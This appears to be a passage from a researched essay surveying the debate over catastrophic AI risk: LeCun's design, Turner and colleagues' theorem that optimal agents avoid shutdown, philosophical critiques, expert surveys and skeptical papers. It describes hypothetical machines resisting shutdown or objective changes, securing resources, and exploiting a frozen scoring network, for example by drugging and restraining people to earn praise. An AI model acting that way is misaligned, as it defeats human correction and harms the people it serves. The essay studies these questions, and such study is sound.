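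Byrnes first argues that some of the suggested drives work against control. A machine that avoids hunger has a reason to secure its own electricity supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Similarly, one that avoids pain has a reason to stop people from causing it, and a curious one to escape dull work. He says removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it reasons to resist control.

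Byrnes's other argument concerns the drives meant to make the machine kind. LeCun doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes guesses that people might watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether the robot is with humans, whether they are happy and whether anyone is praising it. Engineers would then train a network to predict the scores and freeze that network inside the module. A machine that searches for high-scoring plans is also searching, in effect, for the network's mistakes. A robot might get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin so that they thanked it deliriously, or by making films with odd visual textures that happened to fool the network.

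Byrnes admits he may have guessed wrong about what LeCun had in mind, and invites him to clarify. One commenter pointed out that the module would probably receive the machine's internal summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease one of the problems, but thought it would make scoring harder, because people would have to judge summaries they could not read.

In LeCun's defence, every part of the paper is a sketch, and he published it to get this kind of response. Byrnes replies that the machine's motives are a special case. He writes that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and wrote only a few vague sentences about whether it would care about people, everyone would expect that question to be settled before the rest of the work continued. Whether or not one accepts the comparison, Byrnes has shown that the paper lacks the safeguard LeCun promised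 in 2019.

The fixed module also fits badly with LeCun's argument on Facebook that objectives must be open to change, and that the danger lay in an objective nobody could modify. In the paper he makes the core of the objective immutable. He may mean only that the machine must not alter it, and that engineers could install a different module in the next version. Engineers could also adjust the trainable critic. But he rules out "external modifications" as well, and a referee would surely have asked how people could correct a mistake.

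### A theorem about keeping options open

People other than LeCun and Russell wrote the reviewed work on their disagreement. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites LeCun and Zador's op-ed for the view that fear of power-seeking machines comes from treating machines like people, then examines the question mathematically. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021, so the op-ed's main claim reached a recognized venue as a view that other researchers wanted to test.

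Suppose a robot can shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and steer toward any of three others. If four different rewards are assigned at random to the four outcomes, the highest is equally likely to fall on each, so the robot does best by staying on for 3/4 of these random goals (18 of the 24 possible assignments). If staying on made 99 outcomes available, the share would be 99%. The robot needs no survival instinct for this result, which follows entirely from the number of outcomes each option makes available.

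Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They start with any reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. Suppose two actions lead to different sets of long-run outcomes, and relabelling some states would make the first action's set part of the second's. Under some further conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the second action as favour the first. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so for most shuffles an agent that maximizes its average reward avoids it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

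They also define power, as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being there, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3.

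This shows that, at least for ideal agents, not having evolved does not imply having no reason to survive. Turner and colleagues state that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, not from anthropomorphism.

They also acknowledge that the result covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, while real tasks are usually only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. An action that leads to more power is not always the best one, and in one of their examples such an action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. They conjecture that agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone. They write that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

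A further limit is that the reward used in training doesn't automatically become the trained system's goal. Reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, which doesn't by itself determine what the system ends up pursuing.

The theorem's most important limit for LeCun's argument is that it covers only "most" reward functions. It counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, but engineers do not choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good objective, though they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. LeCun's claim about safeguards is that designers will succeed. A theorem about random goals can't refute that, and this one allows the reward function with the 0.2 penalty.

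### Philosophers attack the convergence argument

Some philosophers think that even random goals are less alarming than the theorem suggests. In *Instrumental Divergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks what decision theory can predict about its choices.

Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is consistent with the 3/4 result, because the robot is as likely to prefer shutting down as any one particular outcome, but prefers it to the best of three outcomes only a quarter of the time. Gallow also finds this effect, and calls it a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds two other biases, one towards acts that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires. He finds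 no general bias towards self-preservation, resources or better technology.

A preference for having more options is not the same as a preference for survival. Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. An outcome can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

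He also criticizes models in which an agent cares only about a limited description of the results, including Turner and colleagues' work. A real agent might also care about how those results come about. If Sia mainly wants to calculate digits of π, for example, it might prefer not to stop calculating to conquer anyone. He concludes that the biases he found at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair", a caution that applies equally to armchair claims that AI is safe.

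One of Gallow's results is awkward for LeCun. In a simple case, Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change its desires and end up with a fixed one. With identical random distributions, it prefers to keep its desires two times in three, because it can then pick the better of two outcomes. LeCun's plan for unforeseen behaviour is to have people change the machine's objective. A coffee robot with a 10% chance that engineers will reassign it to tea faces the same calculation as it did with the off switch. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which *Philosophical Studies* also accepted, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this part of the convergence thesis, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, LeCun's plan has one less obstacle, though an agent might still resist for other reasons.

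The same journal accepted another critique, Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Sharadin asks what it means for an act to "promote" a goal and argues that the leading accounts of promotion don't support the frightening conclusion.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first claim does not imply the other two. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he thinks Turner and colleagues offer little support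 for it.

He also uses their counting method to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve possible outcomes and the rest of the world has three, then 12/15, or 80%, of random goals favour going to Dreamland. Either the problem has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But if it would, the number of outcomes doesn't tell us what an agent will do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number. This seems to undercut any forecast that rests on counting alone. The objection doesn't apply to the coffee robot, whose goal is known and whose calculation involves no counting.

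Thorstad helps LeCun's case most on safeguards. Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best available, and it refused, saying that the aim was to save lives, not create needless harm. If a machine understands what people mean, nobody has to list every forbidden act in advance, and the problem with the million-point penalty largely goes away.

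One polite answer is weak evidence, though, because a model's reply to a hypothetical question doesn't test what it does when it has a task, some tools and a way to avoid being stopped. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. His argument also fits language models better than LeCun's design. He says it is easy to see how objectives could go badly wrong if people had to formalize and hard-code them, and LeCun's design comes close to that because it includes a hard-wired module that outputs a single number.

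*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the convergence thesis while taking these criticisms seriously. It finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and concludes that the idea predicts more about future systems if they will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This gives some weight to LeCun and Zador's points about physical limits and retaliation, since grabbing power is risky while people can fight back. Neither the op-ed nor the theorem establishes how long people will be able to do so, which depends on future capabilities.

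Critics of the convergence thesis support LeCun better than his own op-ed does, and some of their work has been peer reviewed. But their arguments don't depend on evolution, and they support only the claim that one argument for the risk is weak. Gallow doesn't say the danger is negligible.

### LeCun on fooling yourself

LeCun has kept to his view, including at the Munk debate in 2023. He has since left Meta and is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he tells the Google executive James Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day match humans in every domain. He says that "we will still be their boss" even when they are better than scientists at research, because people use these tools to help themselves and will go on telling them what to work on. This reason describes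 only what people intend, and the owner of Russell's robot also intended to stay in charge.

Manyika doesn't ask about catastrophe or power-seeking, and LeCun doesn't bring them up, but they do discuss why scientists should publish. LeCun says an unpublished advance isn't research, because you can fool yourself. In company laboratories, he has seen ideas that no one had challenged or checked rise through the hierarchy and look amazing. Having a paper refereed can be a brutal experience, he says, and the system has its flaws, but it protects researchers from this kind of self-deception.

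His claim about power-seeking does poorly by that standard. He has defended it publicly against able critics, which is more than many people do. But referees have examined the question mainly through other people's papers, and the best of those undermines his original argument from evolution. His fallback claim, that designers can easily write safeguards into the objective, is technical, and he could submit it for review. He would have to write down an intrinsic cost, say which situations it covers, and show that a capable planner trained with it leaves its off switch alone.

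In 2019 LeCun could say that it was too early, because nobody had the beginnings of a design. He published one in 2022, and he told Manyika that he now devotes all his efforts to building systems that learn predictive models of the world.

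## Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of AI researchers

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, offered survey data where Ng and LeCun had offered arguments. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers with a long record of significant contributions. Etzioni published the results that September in an *MIT Technology Review* article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He blamed alarming news coverage largely on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he thought relied on surveys of the wrong people.

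Etzioni asked the Fellows one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The Fellows first read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
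| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that, for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

### A question about dates and a headline about danger

Etzioni didn't ask the Fellows whether AI was a threat. The headline follows from their answers only if something more than 25 years away is no threat and AI short of superintelligence is no threat either. Etzioni doesn't argue for either assumption. The answer "more than 25 years" also covers both 2042 and the year 3000. One Fellow commented that superintelligence would most likely take centuries, but Etzioni could not tell from the poll how many of the other 53 meant anything like that.

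The article's title overstates its argument. Etzioni lists the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI, and he concludes only that the data don't support predictions of its arrival on the foreseeable horizon. Editors usually write headlines, so the overstatement may not be his. As of November 2019, AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* listed the article under the softer title "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", though the Fellows hadn't said that either.

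Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had taken part in the poll, replied in the same magazine that autumn with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's total of 92.5% included one of the best-known people warning about AI. Bostrom would probably have given the same answer, since he had written that the expert surveys put too little weight on late dates. If Russell and Bostrom belong in the same category as someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, the size of that category doesn't show how many experts believe in the danger.

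Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Their warning about underestimating technology was less convincing. They cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called energy from atoms "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They chose this example as selectively as Ng chose his false alarms.

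Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016, in a note that the magazine printed below their reply. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three of them agreed that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, and that his article had "offered unique data on this topic". On their remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". The apology partly took up the criticism, but it concerned manners. He didn't explain how data about dates could settle whether AI is dangerous.

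### What a methods reviewer would have asked

A reviewer would probably have objected first that the poll didn't ask for probabilities. A Fellow who thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving by 2041 and one who thought it had a 1% chance would both sensibly have chosen "more than 25 years". Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided this problem in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the survey Etzioni was criticizing, by asking for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Among the most-cited AI authors, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Most people with those views would also have told Etzioni "more than 25 years", so his results don't contradict the earlier survey.

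The AI researcher Toby Walsh came to much the same view. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he found that the two surveys look similar if Etzioni's question means "by when is it 90% likely?". But he thought the question too ambiguous, and the answer options too coarse, to support many conclusions. Walsh has written skeptically about superintelligence himself, so he had no obvious reason to be hard on Etzioni. His paper later appeared in a journal, and its few sentences on the poll seem to be the closest the poll came to formal review.

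Another problem is that 113 of the 193 Fellows didn't answer. The share of all Fellows who would say "more than 25 years" or "never" could be anywhere from 38%, if all 113 expected superintelligence within 25 years, to 97%, if none did. The lower figure is very unlikely, but Etzioni doesn't compare the Fellows who replied with those who didn't. He does admit that surveys have "limited scientific value" because they are sensitive to wording and to the choice of respondents.

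Etzioni's complaint about Bostrom's sample was fair, though. About two-thirds of Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences that the two had organized or hosted. Asked to assume that such machines would exist, attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, while the most-cited authors put it at 8%. (Etzioni also complained that Bostrom's book omitted the response rates and the wording, but the survey paper has both.) Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors had replied, so putting the same question to 80 Fellows would have been useful, and might even have supported a milder version of his headline.

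Müller and Bostrom describe a much earlier poll, from about 1972, in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### Researchers' answers about extinction

The largest survey of AI researchers is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its lead author compiled the AI Impacts lists described earlier. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading venues the year before. They registered their analysis plan in advance, and the paper passed peer review and appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

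Every participant had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Each also got one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
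| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A 2016 survey in the same series, conducted the same year as Etzioni's poll, also found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. The survey results partly support Etzioni on the question in his headline, since 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, and few people would call a 5% chance of something like extinction no threat. The share was 56% among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, so seniority made little difference. The results also bear on the quiet majority that Ng mentioned in 2023, because most respondents did not consider the risk negligible, even though most were optimistic.

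Skeptics can find support in the same data. Respondents thought "take actions to attain power" was the least likely of eleven traits AI systems might have by 2043. And 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, though the question didn't specify which people or which risks.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. He declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions, because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He argues that asking people to put a number on extinction already promotes the idea that AI might cause it. Respondents could answer zero, but if other skeptics declined for the same reason he did, the results overstate how worried the field is.

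Only 15% of the people contacted took part, a much lower rate than Etzioni's. Grace and colleagues did more to check how this might have affected the results. They paid participants $50, described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, and used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry and those with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but these differences had little connection with people's forecasts. Only about 10% of participants had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists can't have made up most of the sample. None of these checks would detect people like Dietterich, who don't stand out by citations or employer. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Both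 also fund work on reducing AI risk, which is a reason to look closely at the methods, and the team has published enough detail to allow that.

The wording is a more serious weakness. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet it got the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference in shares is small enough to be chance, but the inconsistency suggests that many of the numbers are rough impressions. Wording had a much larger effect on the questions about dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the date for every occupation at 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

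### Whether skeptics know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

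Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the thesis at the centre of LeCun's argument with Russell. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

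That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The sample also included safety researchers, many of them from the fellowship that funded Field's study, who would be expected to know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. The skepticism may also have come first, since people who find the subject silly are unlikely to read about it. Field ran a small experiment that could have helped to separate these explanations. Participants read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Russell, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed. A short excerpt can't teach much, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. Also, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced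 AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them evidently knew the idea without knowing its name.

### Opinion as evidence

All of these surveys measure opinion, which is evidence about the risk only if the respondents are good at this kind of forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a subject often forecast badly, and that many of their own respondents must be wrong because they disagree with each other. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave much lower probabilities of extinction than AI experts did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, answering a version of the extinction question before the event began, gave an average of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers who had answered the original. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the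 subject, so their average doesn't measure the danger any more than Etzioni's 92.5% did.

Expert opinion about AI can also change faster than AI itself. In the summer of 2022, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, which was 38 years away. By October 2023, the date had moved to 2047, or 24 years away. Such machines are not quite Bostrom's superintelligence, but in little more than a year the forecast for them had come within the 25 years that Etzioni treated as the foreseeable horizon. The forecast based on the question about occupations was still far beyond it.

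Etzioni later returned to *MIT Technology Review* with a better test, a list of warning signs that should make people worry, according to a forum post, *new article from oren etzioni*. The signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success on limited versions of the Turing test, such as using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In 2016 he had cited a best score of 48% on pronoun questions of this kind, and language models now get nearly all of them right.

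## Skeptical papers in machine learning's own venues

Ng, LeCun and Etzioni made their best-known claims about AI risk outside peer review, but other skeptics have written papers for AI researchers. Toby Walsh doubts that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace, and Melanie Mitchell doubts that human-level AI is close. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors think researchers should stop aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. None of these papers concludes that catastrophic risk is negligible.

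### Walsh on runaway growth

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gives six reasons to doubt that a version of the intelligence explosion, the "technological singularity", will happen. He defines it as the point when a machine can redesign itself to be more intelligent, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and soon exceeds ours by orders of magnitude.

1. Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thought faster still probably wouldn't play chess.
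2. Human intelligence is one point on a range that starts with cockroaches, so there is no reason to expect a tipping point exactly there.
3. Doing a task well is different from getting better at learning. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself.
4. Each improvement may be smaller than the last.
5. Physics limits any thinking machine, and intelligence may have other limits that nobody has found yet.
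6. Some problems are so hard that even exponential growth in computing power makes little difference, and no ordinary computer can solve others at all.

Walsh presented the paper in February 2016 at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI's annual conference. A version appeared in 2017 in *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes for its members. Workshops usually have lower standards for papers than journals do, but the attendees knew the subject.

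Walsh also got a detailed reply from Yampolskiy (2017), who answered all six points in *The Singularity May Be Near* and thanked Walsh for encouraging him to do so. Yampolskiy had made almost the same list of objections a year before Walsh, but he thinks a singularity is more likely than not.

Some of his answers are weak. He suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess if someone could train it for thousands of years, and says the question will stay open until someone experiments on a simulated dog. A better answer, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), is that a machine might also represent the world in more powerful ways than people do, and so think better as well as faster.

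Yampolskiy's reply to the third point is stronger. He writes that a machine better than people at everything is also better at AI research. This reply applies to Walsh more than it would to many skeptics, because he expects superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Still, even a superhuman researcher might make slow progress, and Yampolskiy calls this objection probably the strongest of the six.

Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, a machine never gets past double its original intelligence, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on only approaches 2. Yampolskiy answers that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper limit, even though its terms also shrink. He's right, but that sum takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, which is too slow to call an explosion. Which pattern real AI research follows is an empirical question, and philosophers have since taken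 it up.

Even if Walsh is right on every point, catastrophe could be likely. He disputes how superhuman machines will arrive, not whether they will, and Carlsmith's case for the risk relies very little on runaway growth. Walsh concludes that AI may change society less dramatically than optimists or pessimists predict. He also wants people to start planning for its effects on work and war, where he thinks even quite limited AI will have a large impact.

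### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blames four mistaken assumptions for the confident predictions about AI that keep turning out to be wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and several carmakers promised self-driving cars by 2020.

The first is that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. She repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

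The second mistake is to assume that whatever people find easy must be easy for machines. Walking down a crowded sidewalk feels effortless only because people don't notice the work their brains are doing. Mitchell criticizes another skeptic, Andrew Ng, for expecting too much of AI in this way. He said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

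The third is taking words like "read" and "understand" literally when they describe software. A program can beat people on a test called "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without being able to read in the ordinary sense.

The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that abstract thought depends on the body, for example through the systems that control movement and the senses.

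The first three mistakes would mainly lead people to expect powerful AI too soon, but a danger that arrives later than expected can still be serious. Some of her evidence is also out of date. She describes common sense as largely missing from AI, but language models have since mastered the pronoun questions that Etzioni cited.

Mitchell discusses catastrophic risk only under the fourth assumption. Her examples are Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, and Stuart Russell's climate control system that lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of people. She thinks both stories assume a machine that is superintelligent but has no common sense. She writes that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and an understanding of the world, and that "it's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated".

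Mitchell reasonably warns against assuming that engineers could build pure rationality. But evidence about human minds is only limited evidence about machines that work differently. Her objection also conflates understanding people with caring about them. Russell's climate system could know that people want to live, yet still pursue the objective it was given. Mitchell doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and she concludes that researchers need a better science of intelligence.

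She posted the paper as a preprint, which needs no referee's approval, but she thanks seven people for comments on a draft, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. She also presented the argument in person to other researchers at a workshop in a project that she leads. The workshop's report, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), describes her opening talk, which had the same title as the paper but listed five fallacies.

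### The same doubts in an op-ed, a debate and a column

Mitchell has made stronger claims elsewhere. In October 2019, *The New York Times* printed an op-ed by Russell that included the climate control example, and soon afterwards printed Mitchell's, *We Shouldn't Be Scared by "Superintelligent A.I."* She argued that speculation about superintelligent machines should not guide policy. That is close to saying that the risk isn't worth attention, a claim that doesn't appear in the 2021 paper. Russell could answer only with a letter or another op-ed, if the editors agreed to run it.

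On 22 June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun argued against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debates in Canada. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to The Hub (2023), which interviewed all four beforehand. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Global Nerdy reports that Mitchell and LeCun won because their side had gained 4% by the end, though a clear majority still supported the motion.

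Bengio and Tegmark could challenge her immediately, unlike readers of a newspaper or preprint. But nobody had time to check a source, and the judges were members of the public. The motion also didn't specify a probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 5%, like the typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey, could reasonably have voted either way. The result shows that a few people changed their minds, but it is weak evidence about who was right.

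Her 2024 column in *Science* was more cautious. It contrasted AI researchers' views of general intelligence with those of people who study human and animal minds, and it left the likely consequences of AGI to long-term research. Columns are not normally peer reviewed, though critics can quote them and write to the journal about them. She stated her view most boldly in the op-ed, on stage and in her interview with *El País*, and was more careful when writing for scientists.

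### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) passed peer review as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field.

They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly believe they agree on a goal.
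- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't prove anyone wrong.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- Money, luck or fashion decides which goals win.
- A promise of "general" ability lets people put off deciding what a system is for.
- Communities and disciplines outside AI have little say.

OpenAI illustrates the first of these traps. It publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports in December 2024, it had agreed with Microsoft that it would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific and varied goals and involving more people in choosing them.

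The paper gives no estimate of catastrophic risk. It comes closest when it says that interested parties project "utopian or dystopian characteristics" onto AGI to support their calls for more power and resources. This remark criticizes the motives of both those who promise utopia and those who warn of disaster.

Someone who believes that AGI would kill everyone could accept the paper's conclusion, since it asks researchers to stop aiming for AGI. The complaint about vagueness also weakens dismissals of the risk, because if nobody can say what AGI is, nobody can be confident that it would be harmless. Carlsmith mostly avoids the problem by naming particular abilities, such as strategy and persuasion.

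The paper also responds to the view that better definitions would solve these problems. Its main example of this view is a proposal by Morris and colleagues to define levels of AGI, much as engineers define levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they "cannot rule out" a version of AGI that avoids the traps, but they argue that a single unifying goal would still crowd out other goals, and that the term "AGI" has attracted too much hype for careful definitions to fix the problem. They offer little evidence for the second claim, which is about how people react to a word.

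They also object to companies publicizing AI research in preprints, because the work then looks scientific without having to meet the usual standards. Skeptics, including Mitchell, post preprints too.

### How conferences review an opinion

ICML has had a separate track for position papers since 2024, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, the NeurIPS track's first chairs, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025), described it as a way for researchers to discuss how their methods affect the world.

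For 2026, ICML asked reviewers to judge whether a paper states a clear position, supports it with reasoning and evidence, shows that it matters and is likely to start a constructive discussion. Reviewers did not have to agree with the position, but it had to be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". Every paper also had to suggest practical steps and include a section answering at least one serious opposing view.

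These rules would suit a dismissal of AI risk quite well. Ng's remark that he struggles to see how AI could cause extinction would not meet them as it stands, because he doesn't say what would prove him wrong. Anyone submitting a paper arguing that the risk is negligible would have to say what would disprove that claim and answer an opposing argument like Carlsmith's.

NeurIPS used similar criteria in 2025 but made the section on opposing views optional. Its reviewing was double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers were not supposed to know each other's names, so in principle a famous skeptic would have received no special treatment.

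The NeurIPS position paper track's first year did not go smoothly. *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the track received nearly 700 papers, gave 496 full consideration, and accepted 40 of those, or about 8%. Authors can usually respond to their reviewers at NeurIPS, but in this track they filled in a survey instead, partly because the organizers worried about authors bullying reviewers. Senior reviewers read the surveys before making decisions, but authors still had less chance to show that an objection was mistaken.

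NeurIPS (2026) said in *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026* that around 35% of reviewers had been unresponsive. It brought back discussion between authors and reviewers, and put more weight on how well a paper argues its position and less on whether the topic will prompt debate. These changes should make acceptance a better sign of quality. However, NeurIPS (2026) found in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that a detection tool flagged 273 of 969 submissions as containing AI-generated text throughout.

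### Looking for a reviewed dismissal

A search of these tracks found no paper arguing that catastrophic risk is negligible. The search covered the titles of all 73 position papers in the computer science bibliography dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) and the abstracts of 84 papers in ICML's *2026 position papers* (2026). It did not cover ICML's 2024 papers, the rest of its 2026 papers or the papers NeurIPS accepted, so those could include a dismissal.

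A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2024 onward, using the query "position paper argues that existential risk from AI is overstated or negligible", returned only one paper, in which Swoboda and colleagues examine popular arguments against the risk.

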